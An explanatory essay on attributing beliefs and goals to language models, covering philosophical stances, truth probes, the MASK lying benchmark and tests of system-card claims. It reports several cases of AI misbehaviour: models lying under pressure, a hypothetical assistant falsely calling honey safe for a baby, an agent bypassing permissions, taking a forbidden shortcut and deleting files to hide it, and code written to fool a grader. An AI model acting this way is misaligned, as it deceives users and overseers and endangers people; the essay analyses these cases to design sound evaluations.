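An agent asked why it deleted a folder may well answer that it thought the files were temporary and wanted to free up space. The operator might conclude the same from the log. This is an intentional explanation, the kind people give for one another's actions.

The belief and the goal explain the deletion only together. The agent would presumably have left the files alone if it had wanted to free up space but believed they were the user's thesis, or if it had believed they were temporary files but had no reason to free up space. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definitions of desire and belief, each of which depends on the other. On his account, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe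 something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true.

A single action therefore isn't enough to determine which belief and goal led to it. The deletion would also make sense if the agent believed the folder held the user's only copies and wanted to do damage. To tell the two explanations apart, the operator would have to look at what else the agent did, such as whether it made a backup first.

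Intentional explanations are popular because they let us predict many actions from a few beliefs and goals. Suppose an agent has ten beliefs and ten goals, and each pairing calls for a different action. We can predict 100 actions from those 20 items, whereas a list of separate rules would need 100 entries. A new belief also changes many predictions at once. If the agent learns that a folder contains a thesis, we would expect it to spare the folder when clearing space, include it in backups and point to it when the user asks where the thesis is. These predictions assume that the agent combines its beliefs and goals sensibly. An agent with 100 unconnected habits could act the same way in all 100 cases, and we would need to test a new case to tell the difference.

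### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to the state of its parts. From the design stance, we assume that it works as its makers intended, as when we expect an alarm clock set for seven to ring at seven without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, we treat it as having beliefs and goals, and expect it to do whatever would serve those goals if the beliefs were true.

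Dennett's best-known example is a chess program, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) also uses. An opponent can't follow the program's calculations, but can predict many of its moves by supposing that it wants to protect its queen. For a language model, the physical stance would involve currents in computer chips. The design stance covers the loop that turns logits into tokens and what training rewarded.

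The intentional stance is justified when it gives good predictions that the other two stances can't give as easily. Anyone who knows that a thermostat turns on the heating below 20 degrees can already predict everything it does, so saying that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes it is at 18 adds no predictions. The tenant's translation app is a harder case. We could predict the "tu" in her letter by supposing that the app believed Paul was a friend, or by using a simple rule that letters beginning with "Hi" and a first name get "tu". If she added a sentence about the rent she owes Paul, the rule would still predict "tu", whereas an app with beliefs about Paul should revise them and switch to "vous". If it switched, and chose a more formal closing as well, we would have some reason to speak of belief.

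Philosophers disagree about what such success would establish. Freire and colleagues treat the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what the system is really like. Goldstein and Levinstein count Dennett among the philosophers who hold that having beliefs is just a matter of being explainable in this way.

### Three readings of "the model believes p"

On the second view, interpretivism, a model believes p if its behaviour is complex enough and we can best explain it by attributing that belief, together with other beliefs and some goals. The model's internal workings don't matter. Representationalists such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor require an internal state that has p as its content and plays the right part in producing behaviour.

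In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers offers a way to postpone the dispute by describing the things we talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes p if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p. Interpretivists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers defines only the new word and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. Two engineers who disagree about machine minds can therefore agree that a model quasi-believes its user lives in Canada, and both expect it to give distances in kilometres.

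| Reading | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretivist | Answers and actions that fit p across many tasks and wordings | Behaviour that changes with irrelevant wording, or a simpler account that predicts as well |
| Representationalist | An internal state that carries p, and whose alteration changes behaviour to match | No such state, or a state that carries p but that the network doesn't use |
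| Quasi-belief | The same as the interpretivist reading | The same, but no discovery about the network's insides would matter |

An interpretivist and a representationalist can disagree about the same model. Two models might always give the same answers about Texas, even though one has an internal state for the fact that Dallas is in Texas and uses it for every question that depends on that fact, while the other has stored each answer separately. An interpretivist would say that both believe Dallas is in Texas. A representationalist would say that only the first does, and wants evidence like the experiment in which Anthropic's researchers replaced Texas features with California ones and the model answered "Sacramento".

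Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the definition of quasi-desire is too generous. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, yet it seems to differ from a language model in more than degree. He thinks philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. But a real desire to know more about someone would also lead to other behaviour, such as using what the person said to choose a better question later, and ELIZA did very little of that. A demanding standard of interpretation would therefore exclude ELIZA, though the definition does depend on how demanding the standard is. Chalmers accepts that models behave too inconsistently in some areas to have quasi-beliefs there, but thinks they are consistent enough elsewhere to have many.

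Saying that a model has "quasi-beliefs" leaves open whether it has real beliefs. But readers may also easily take the prefix to mean that the model has only fake beliefs, which is a separate claim that needs its own argument.

### Evidence for representations, and doubts about desires

Goldstein and Levinstein make the representationalist case by taking conditions from several theories of mental representation and arguing that language models meet each of them. For example, a model's internal states must carry information about the world and affect what the model does. One of their main examples is a small model that other researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without any description of the board or the rules. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to guess from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty.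 The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. The model also did more than memorise games. Every game starts with one of four moves, and when the researchers left all games with one of these openings out of the training data, the model played them just as well as the rest.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. For the Othello model there is also evidence of use, because altering its representation of the board changed its moves. But representing the board is not enough for belief. On most theories, a belief must also combine with desires to guide action, and Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious on this point.

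Coding agents show some promising signs of having desires. They break a task into parts, write a plan, run tests and change the plan when a test fails, which we naturally describe in terms of goals. But the user supplies the goal, so the agent's apparent desire may only reflect the instruction. Most agents also start each session without any memory of the last, and their behaviour has several sources, including pre-training, post-training, the developer's hidden instructions and the user's request. If these conflict, the agent may have a patchwork of tendencies and no coherent set of desires.

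Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious problem. A slight change in wording can make a model behave very differently, which is hard to reconcile with the model pursuing a single goal by whatever means are available. They suggest two possible replies. One is that each session produces a separate agent, so the agent playing chess today wants to win and doesn't care about the poem another agent wrote yesterday. The other is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, underlies all the variation, and the model sometimes says things it doesn't believe.

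The second reply is risky, because almost any answer can seem like an attempt to please somebody. Like calling a model sycophantic, the reply explains one answer only if it also predicts others. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the evidence for beliefs and desires is inconclusive. They expect representationalists to settle the question more easily than interpretivists, because researchers can inspect everything inside a network.

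### Whose belief it is

"The model believes p" also doesn't specify what has the belief. It could be the network, which is the same for every user, the persona, which is the character whose words the network produces, or something that exists only for one conversation. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a medieval sailor, and the sailor remarks that the sun goes round the earth. The sailor believes this in the sense that characters in novels believe things. The helpful assistant that the same network plays in other conversations doesn't believe it, and it isn't clear that the network itself has any view about the sun.

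Chalmers argues that we talk to something tied to a conversation and its memory, not to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. This view fits some failures well. Suppose a user mentions on Monday that a folder contains her thesis, and on Tuesday an agent without access to that conversation deletes the folder. The Tuesday agent never had the belief that the folder contained her thesis, so it didn't forget or ignore it. But a developer can't use a belief that lasts for one conversation to predict what will happen in the next. That requires something that persists, such as a character that reappears in every conversation.

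Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" make it tempting to see these systems as more human-like than they are. He and his colleagues later proposed describing a chatbot's dialogue as role-play, which lets us say that the character has beliefs and goals without saying that the network does. This helps explain why a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. The claim is baffling if read as the model's sincere belief about its own body, but it is an ordinary line for a shopkeeper character, because the shopkeepers in the training text have bodies and clothes.

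Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, finds the role-play account incomplete. Role-play normally requires someone to play the role. An actor who plays Hamlet has beliefs and goals of his own, and the comparison doesn't tell us whether a network has anything similar. Shevlin also doubts that users can keep up the attitude of a theatre audience when companies design chatbots to make them drop it.

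### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops the idea of role-play into a theory of how training works. It suggests that a network learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, because predicting a story or an argument on a forum requires some model of the people in it. Post-training then selects and refines one character, called the Assistant. Users mostly interact with this character, so its traits largely explain what an AI product does.

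The theory predicts that a training example will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response to that prompt. This would explain a result that surprised many researchers. Models trained to write insecure code in response to simple requests also began to express a wish to harm people, though nothing in the code mentioned harm. Someone who secretly inserts security holes is more likely than most people to be malicious. When researchers changed the training prompts so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, the wider misbehaviour did not appear. The code was the same in both cases, but writing insecure code on request is weaker evidence of malice.

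Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside networks. In GPT-4o, researchers found a feature that strongly controlled this kind of misbehaviour and was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. Other researchers found a direction in the activations that tracks how Assistant-like the current character is, and this direction existed before post-training. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that such findings may be biased. Features left over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make them overrepresented among the features researchers find.

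The theory also suggests that the reward behind ChatGPT's goblins should have spread other playful habits, but OpenAI's published figures cover only the creatures.

On this basis, Marks and colleagues recommend anthropomorphic reasoning, which means treating the Assistant as if it had a human-like psychology. They recommend this only for the Assistant character and accept that attributing beliefs or goals to the network may be a mistake. In one of their examples, a developer who wants a model to keep its hidden instructions secret could train it to say either that it has no instructions or that it can't reveal them. The first answer is a lie, so the theory predicts that training the model to give it would make the Assistant more willing to lie elsewhere.

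### Where the persona may not be enough

Some behaviour doesn't look like that of any character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed in its chain of thought, answered that the equation was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct. Marks and colleagues think the network was trying to portray a consistent Assistant and failed, much as an actor might when given contradictory stage directions. They attribute other strange errors, such as the claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to the network's limited abilities.

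These explanations are plausible, but they make the theory harder to refute. If human-like behaviour supports the theory and other behaviour only shows that the network performed the character badly, few observations could count against it. Independent evidence about the network's limitations would help. If a model compares decimals correctly when it plays a schoolteacher but not when it plays the Assistant, the Assistant's error can't be explained by the network lacking the ability.

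Marks and colleagues are more concerned about whether the network has goals of its own. People illustrate one extreme view with a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. In this view, the network is the monster and plays the Assistant for purposes nobody understands. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own.

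An intermediate possibility is that something simple chooses among characters. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a network can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the network to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob is truthful when he says he doesn't know who won, so the system deceives the user without any character lying, and someone who asked what the Assistant believed would find no false statement to explain.

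An experiment with coin flips suggests that the Assistant's preferences also affect what the model writes in the user's turn. The researchers wrote a user message saying that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would get a probability problem about dice if a coin came up heads, and a request for a program to help poison a city's water if it came up tails. They ended the message just before the result and had the model complete it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, it favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while the same network before post-training typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

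This is hard to reconcile with a network that neutrally predicts what a user would write. But it doesn't show that the network has goals, because the Assistant's traits might carry over into other text. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their theory is. They also expect that much more post-training could produce goals that belong to no character, though they saw no sign that the theory became less useful as post-training grew during 2025.

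### Whether a mechanical description makes the words redundant

A common objection to all such language is that a model is just predicting the next token, or just multiplying matrices, which leaves nothing for beliefs to explain. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) replies that this argument must also assume that accepting the mechanical explanation means rejecting the mental one, and that the mechanical explanation is the better of the two.

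Describing a language model as matrix multiplication may not rule out describing it in terms of beliefs and goals, because we already explain human behaviour at several levels. A woman goes to the kitchen because she wants coffee and believes there is some there, and she also goes because of what her neurons and muscles did. Few people think the second explanation refutes the first. Anyone who thinks matrix multiplication rules out belief has to explain why neurons don't. The training objective doesn't rule out belief either, since predicting the next token covers many different tasks. For example, a network might well learn to reason in order to complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is".

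They argue that the second premise fails because the mechanical explanation is uninformative. "It multiplied matrices" applies equally to a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, so it doesn't help predict which one the model will give. They compare this with a test of whether a model can track other people's beliefs. In the test, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the model has to say where Sally will look. If the model answers correctly because it can represent Sally's false belief, it should also succeed in unfamiliar stories about people who are mistaken.

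Grzankowski and colleagues recognise that some mechanical explanations do compete with mental ones. The training text is full of descriptions of feelings, which is probably enough to explain why a model writes that it feels happy, whether or not it feels anything. They also distinguish next-token prediction from superficial pattern matching. Superficial pattern matching is a rival to the claim that the model understands Sally, because a model that only matched patterns would be expected to fail when the story changed in small ways.

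The same distinction applies to Gemma's error about the range of a random-number function. One could say that Gemma had a false belief about the arithmetic, or instead that it relied on the parameters' names. The explanation based on names predicts when the error disappears, while saying that Gemma multiplied matrices does not.

The reply from levels of explanation removes an objection, but it doesn't show that any model has beliefs. To make that case, Grzankowski and colleagues defend modest inflationism, which allows us to attribute states such as beliefs to a model when there is an undemanding account of those states and the model satisfies it. Fodor's account is one candidate. They admit that it may be false or incomplete as an account of human belief, but say that a model that satisfied it would still have a simpler mental state, which they call F-belief. Attributing consciousness to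 a model requires much stronger evidence.

### What listeners add to the words

People who read "the model believed the files were temporary" will think of what they know about people rather than of F-belief. Someone who believes that files are temporary will usually still believe it tomorrow, say so if asked, and feel some discomfort on learning they were wrong. Philosophers disagree about which of these are part of belief and which merely accompany it in humans. For a model, each is a separate claim, and usually nobody has tested more than one or two of them.

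People readily attribute minds to things. In an experiment by Heider and Simmel, participants watched triangles and circles move around and described pursuit, conflict and fear. Users of the chatbot ELIZA credited it with understanding, although its replies followed simple rules. Freire and colleagues suspect that people may do this even when they know they are talking to a computer. They note that the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever distinguish language models from ELIZA because the impression of a mind persists with language models but soon fades with ELIZA. But a longer-lasting impression could be a stronger version of the same illusion.

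Surveys suggest that many people take the impression seriously. Shevlin cites a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming in which about two-thirds of participants gave a probability above zero that ChatGPT has conscious experiences. This threshold is so low that the median AI researcher in a survey reported by Freire and colleagues would also meet it, with an estimated 1% chance that a conscious AI system already existed in 2024. The result is more striking in a second survey that Shevlin cites, where about a third of more than 3,000 people in 70 countries said they had at some point believed that their chatbot was sentient or conscious.

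Some people have acted on such beliefs. In 2022, the engineer Blake Lemoine sought legal representation for Google's chatbot LaMDA. Shevlin also mentions cases of psychosis and suicide in which the belief that a chatbot had a mind often played a part. These cases involve long, personal conversations, so they are weak evidence about the effect of one verb in a technical report.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of wording. Freire and colleagues suggest that a sentence such as "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" encourages readers to imagine a speaker, but they concede that grammar may only reinforce a tendency that has other causes. A direct test would give two groups the same account of an agent deleting a folder, except that one version would say the agent "believed the files were temporary" and the other that it "treated the files as temporary after reading the note".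 Both groups would then predict what the agent does in a new session without the note. If the first group more often expected the agent to delete the folder again, the word "believed" would have led them to assume a memory that the agent doesn't have.

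## Explaining an output by what the model believed

In an invented example, an online grocer runs a sales assistant built on a language model. A father asks whether honey is suitable for his eight-month-old son, and the assistant replies that it is. The reply is false and dangerous, because honey can contain spores that cause botulism in babies under a year old. The grocer wants to know why the assistant gave that answer.

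The model may have had the fact wrong, or it may have known the fact and said otherwise because it was following the grocer's hidden instructions never to discourage a purchase. It may also have had no stable view, in which case the next parent might have received the opposite reply. These explanations call for different fixes. Adding feeding advice to the prompt should correct a mistake, but it may do little if the model was following the grocer's instructions.

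### Asking again without the pressure

The grocer can tell the explanations apart by asking the same question in new conversations, with and without the sales instructions, and comparing the answers. Here are three possible results from 20 answers each, where "yes" means the baby can have honey.

| Explanation | Neutral question | With the sales instructions |
|---|---|---|
| The model had it wrong | 19 yes, 1 no | 19 yes, 1 no |
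| It had it right and said otherwise | 1 yes, 19 no | 18 yes, 2 no |
| It had no stable view | 11 yes, 9 no | 18 yes, 2 no |

In the second row, the model reliably gives the right answer until the instructions reverse it. In the third row, the instructions also push the answers towards "yes", but the model had no settled answer to reverse, so saying that it knew better would be misleading.

A model that answered at random would split 19 to 1 or more unevenly only about once in 25,000 attempts. Random answers could easily produce an 11 to 9 split, but with only 20 answers, the true share of "yes" answers could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. The grocer should also vary the wording. At temperature zero, a model gives almost the same reply to the same words every time, so 20 matching answers to one wording wouldn't show how stable its view is.

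*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) turned this comparison into a large test of honesty. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and is made with the intent that someone accept it as true. It takes the belief to be the model's answer to a neutral question, provided that the model answers related questions consistently. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should also send a traveller to Paris when asked for directions to the French capital.

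The test has 1,500 examples. Each contains a factual claim, such as one about the US poverty rate in 2020, and a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. The researchers also ask the model a neutral question about the claim three times and, for yes/no claims, add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, the researchers record "no belief" and don't count the response as a lie. They avoid prompts that offer supposed new evidence, because these might change the model's belief.

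*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), a later paper that uses MASK to test a way of making models more honest, lists six kinds of pressure. In one, the model has to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. In another, it must either repeat or correct a falsehood it produced earlier. A third needs no neutral question, because the hidden instructions state the facts and then encourage the model to give the user a false account.

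Ren and colleagues counted lies in 63% of examples for Grok 2, 44.5% for GPT-4o and 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the percentages are out of date. A more lasting result is that models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of .87 with accuracy and −.60 with honesty.

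The second correlation probably exaggerates the problem. The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, including those where the model had no belief. A small model can therefore get a high honesty score partly because it has few beliefs to contradict. Larger models answered the neutral questions more consistently, so more of their false statements could qualify as lies.

The belief label is also imperfect, since a model that answered five yes/no questions at random would give consistent answers one time in 16. Ren and colleagues checked their labels by asking GPT-4o about its replies afterwards, in a way meant to remove the pressure. Its admissions and denials of lying matched the labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. This supports the labels, but GPT-4o could have recognised a false statement by rereading it. Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful was more informative.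 It raised the honesty score of Llama-2-7B, a small older model, by 12.2%. The instruction contained no facts about poverty rates or anything else, so ignorance can't have caused the false statements it prevented.

### Reading truth from the activations

Neutral questions show what a model answers in other contexts, but finding out what it represents at the moment it gives a false reply requires looking inside the network. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that the usual ways of measuring belief don't transfer to models. To learn whether a person thinks P is more likely than Q, we can offer them a choice between a dollar if P and a dollar if Q. A model can't receive the dollar and may not care about money, but researchers can read and alter every number inside it.

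The usual tool is a truth probe, which resembles the probe that read the board in the Othello model. Researchers build one in four steps:

1. They collect sentences whose truth nobody disputes, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and label each one true or false.
2. They run each sentence through the model and save its activations at one layer, often those at the last token.
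3. They train the probe to predict the labels from the activations alone, without seeing the sentences.
4. They test it on sentences that it has not encountered.

In the simplest kind of probe, the probability that a sentence is true is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · a + b))),

where a is the list of activations, and training sets the direction w and the constant b. If the probe works on new sentences, the activations contain something that goes along with truth. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether that something is like a belief. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

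Their standard of accuracy requires the probe to find mostly true beliefs on subjects where the model should have them. We attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain its success, and false beliefs would rarely do that. But researchers can only check accuracy on settled facts, which tend to share other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. A probe that had learned to detect either property instead of truth would score just as well.

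Coherence requires a probe's results to fit together. If the probe rates "Paris is in France" as true, it should rate "Paris is not in France" as false, and its rating of "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" should fit its ratings of the two parts. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to one. Coherence isn't enough to show that the probe tracks what the model believes, because what most Westerners believe may also be fairly coherent.

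Uniformity requires the same probe to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Use requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output.

Early probes fell far short of the standard of coherence. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes that were very accurate on sentences without negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is about chance. This happened even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

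Later research suggests a reason, according to Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They describe work by Bürger and colleagues, who found two directions related to truth. One tracks truth in general, and the other also depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. In a simplified version, let t be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let n be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. A probe that mixes the two directions then gives the score

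αt + βtn.

For affirmative sentences, the probe's score is (α + β)t, so it separates true from false well, whatever the mixture. For negated sentences, the score is (α − β)t, which is always zero if α and β are equal, so the probe does no better than chance. Training only on affirmative sentences would not reveal this problem. Bürger and colleagues argue that the general direction, by contrast, works on new statements and unfamiliar topics.

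Friedman and Duede also cite Marks and Tegmark (2024), who found that in large enough models a truth direction learned from one set of statements carried over to other sets. These results satisfy much of what the standards of accuracy and uniformity require.

### Why finding a fact doesn't show that the model used it

Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a company that has a language model interview job candidates and recommend whom to hire. A probe could probably detect a candidate's gender from the activations, if only because first names reveal it, but that wouldn't show that gender affected the recommendation. To find out, someone would have to change the name or alter the activations and see whether the recommendation changed.

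The same applies to truth. Suppose that just before the grocer's assistant replies "yes", a probe rates "Honey is dangerous for babies" as true. Researchers could then shift the activations along the probe's direction until the probe rates the sentence as false. If the model now answers "yes" to neutral questions too, it was using the representation to answer them. If weakening or strengthening the representation doesn't change the sales replies, the model wasn't using it to produce those replies. It would still be true in a sense that the model "knew better", but that knowledge would not have affected what the father read.

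Marks and Tegmark changed whether a model treated a statement as true or false by altering its activations along a particular direction. This is evidence that the model uses that direction, at least when its task is to judge a statement. It doesn't follow that the model also uses it when writing a recipe or running a command.

### Whether there is one belief to find

A truth probe is meant to find a single internal representation of truth that the model can use for any purpose. An experiment about bananas suggests that a model may not have one.

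Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" The model answered "Yes", and when they replaced "yellow" with "red", it answered "No". The answers depended on two sets of attention heads, the units in an attention layer that each carry information between positions in the text. The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

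One set, which the researchers call concordance heads, responded when the features for the colour and the fruit matched. These heads activated features for plausible properties of things, then features for a correct answer. The discordance heads responded to a mismatch and activated features for false statements. When the researchers strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in the input to these heads, the model's answer to the original question changed to "No".

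The same heads helped Haiku check that 18 + 5 = 23. Here too, there was no clear sign that Haiku calculated the sum first, and it seemed to detect that 18 and 23 are five apart. People take similar shortcuts when they reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 because the number is far too big. Kamath and colleagues call their account of the heads preliminary, but think it supports the view that models have separate mechanisms for producing an answer and checking one.

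MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2026) makes a bolder claim, that one part of the model supplies the fact that bananas are yellow and another part supplies the fact that "Bananas are yellow" is true. The experiment didn't compare the two directly, because both prompts asked Haiku to check a colour, not to name one. The case for a separate mechanism rests on the missing calculation and on similar findings in other models.

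Joshua Batson, one of the researchers, told MIT Technology Review that a model that contradicts itself is like a book that recommends pizza on one page and pasta on another. It makes no sense to ask which the book really prefers. The comparison is useful but goes too far, because a model's mechanisms can share information, unlike the pages of a book. Both sets of heads in Haiku drew on features for the banana and the colour, and a model will presumably both name the right colour and confirm it when the fact is this familiar.

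For less familiar facts, the mechanisms could produce different answers. The grocer should ask both "Which foods should an eight-month-old avoid?" and "Can an eight-month-old have honey?" Suppose the model always lists honey in answer to the first question and always replies "yes" to the second. If the 20 neutral questions included both kinds, the answers might well split 11 to 9, which would look like indecision even though the model answered each kind consistently. Some philosophers similarly describe people as having fragmented beliefs that come out in different situations. The grocer could then explain the assistant's reply better by identifying which kind of question produces the error, without trying to decide what the model really believes.

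### Logging a model's thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes the more ambitious aim of interpreting AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, states such as believing or wanting that something is the case. His long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. For the grocer's assistant, the record might contain the beliefs that the child is eight months old and that honey can cause botulism, along with the goal of making a sale.

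Much current research identifies features for concepts, such as Texas or bananas. Chalmers argues that identifying concepts isn't enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the system might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition doesn't determine the system's attitude toward it. A system that represents a group of people as unsuccessful might believe that they are, want them to be, or be supposing it for the sake of argument. To avoid a dispute about minds, he allows for generalized attitudes, which even a thermostat could have.

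He also distinguishes dispositional beliefs from occurrent ones. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, though the belief is inactive. In a neural network, dispositional beliefs would be in the weights, the numbers fixed by training, while occurrent beliefs would be in the activations.

A neutral question about babies and honey may itself activate the information about botulism. The answer therefore reveals a dispositional belief, but doesn't show that the information was active when the assistant was trying to sell honey. The model might have contradicted what it was representing at that moment, or the information might never have been active. Most people would call only the first case a lie, but MASK would count both as lies.

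The grocer could test this by adding a sentence about botulism to the conversation and leaving the sales instructions in place. If the assistant then replies "no", the information was probably inactive before. If it still replies "yes", the instructions outweigh the information even when the conversation states it.

### Testing belief in varied settings

Friedman and Duede doubt that readings of a model's internals can identify beliefs on their own. Their main example is the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between belief and acceptance. Accepting something means treating it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer, for instance, may accept throughout a trial that her client is innocent.

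An acceptance can influence what someone does, apply to many subjects and fit with the person's other commitments, so it could meet much the same standards as a belief. But acceptances vary with what is at stake, while beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one situation to another. Detecting this difference requires observing the system in many situations, but an ordinary truth probe uses only labelled sentences.

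They draw a parallel with research on weakly electric fish, which produce electric fields to sense objects in the dark. Scientists had studied the fish's nervous system using signals that covered the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that such signals resemble communication from other fish, while prey produce narrow, local signals. When they tried narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed.

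For language models, Friedman and Duede suggest varying the training and hidden instructions, the kind of request, the tools available and how much of the earlier conversation the model can see. In the grocer's case, an investigator could ask about honey in a quiz, in a request for a week of baby meals and during a sale. A mistaken belief should produce the same error in all three, and medical guidance should correct it. If the error appears only when a sale depends on it, "the model accepted that honey was safe" would be more accurate than "the model believed it".

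This is a good objection to relying on probes alone, but probes can still be useful. Researchers can run a probe in all these situations and check whether its reading changes along with the answer. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that behaviour can mislead too, since a model might act differently when it detects a test. Reading the activations may then alert researchers to a problem that the answers alone would not reveal.

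### What "the model knew" implies

AI companies already make claims about belief in their system cards. *Would this change your answer?* gives two recent examples: that a model regarded getting around its permissions as legitimate, and that "the model knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehavior". The researchers point out that such claims often suggest a counterfactual without stating it. The first claim is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed its permissions had it thought that doing so was illegitimate.

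One could test that by giving the model better evidence about what is legitimate. Suppose it bypasses the permissions in 20 of 30 runs, and the investigator then adds a note to the project's documentation explaining that the restriction is deliberate and protects customer data. If the bypass almost disappears, that supports the reassuring reading that the model had thought the bypass was legitimate. If it still happens in 18 of 30 runs, the model's view of legitimacy, whatever it was, made little difference. A direct order not to bypass the permissions would be a weaker test, because a model with no view of legitimacy might also obey it.

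Suppose an agent takes a forbidden shortcut and then writes code that deletes the files showing what it did. The claim that it was concealing the shortcut suggests that it would have acted differently if there had been nothing to conceal. To test this, an investigator could copy the record of the run up to just before the cleanup code and change the copy's instructions to permit the shortcut. Everything else stays the same, including the leftover files. The investigator then continues each version 30 times.

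| | Deletes the files, shortcut forbidden | Deletes the files, shortcut permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Result A | 24 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Result B | 24 of 30 | 4 of 30 |

In result A, the agent deletes the files about equally often in both versions. It may have represented the files as evidence of misbehaviour, but that doesn't explain the deletion. In result B, the deletions depend on whether the shortcut was forbidden, so the agent must have had that information and used it. This supports the counterfactual, but leaves open whether the agent was trying to hide the files or had some other reason to remove them.

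In a weaker sense, "knew" means only that the model had the information. To test that, the investigator could stop the run just before the cleanup and ask several copies of the model whether deleting the files would hide anything from the user. If they consistently answered "yes", that would show that the model could recognise the concealment, but not that it had done so before being asked.

Tools that read activations might fill that gap, but *Would this change your answer?* notes that investigators often take these readings after the model has acted. A model that has just written deceptive code may well represent the deception, as any careful reader of the transcript would, even if it did not intend to deceive. A reading from before the first line of code would be better evidence of intent.

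The researchers also observe that most case studies in system cards don't report what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone. If a reader without the tool would also have said the code concealed misbehaviour, the tool may have added little. In the CHIVE tests, such tools didn't improve predictions of what an edit would change. The researchers suggest that sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer representations than the simple errors in their tests, but nobody has shown that this makes causal claims more reliable.

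### When the word "believed" adds a prediction

The explanation "because it believed honey was safe", like "because it is sycophantic", is useful only if it predicts outputs that a simpler description would not. If the assistant believed that honey was safe for babies, it should put honey in a porridge recipe for an eight-month-old, leave it off a list of foods to avoid, and give the same advice in French. A simpler rule, such as "the assistant says yes when customers ask about products", would not predict these outputs.

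An investigator can compare the two explanations by writing down what each predicts for a set of new prompts before running them. Suppose the assistant includes honey in 27 of 30 baby recipes, and replies "no" when a customer asks whether a certain brand of peanut butter is free of nuts. The belief correctly predicted the recipes, and the rule's prediction about the peanut butter was wrong. If the assistant instead leaves honey out of all the recipes but recommends every product it sells, the rule is the better explanation of the answer the father received.

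Distinguishing what the model believed from what it said is useful for the same reason. If the model had the fact right but said otherwise, removing the sales instructions should correct the reply, and adding information about babies should help less. If it had the fact wrong, we should see the opposite. Testing both changes takes a few dozen runs, and the result shows the grocer what to fix.

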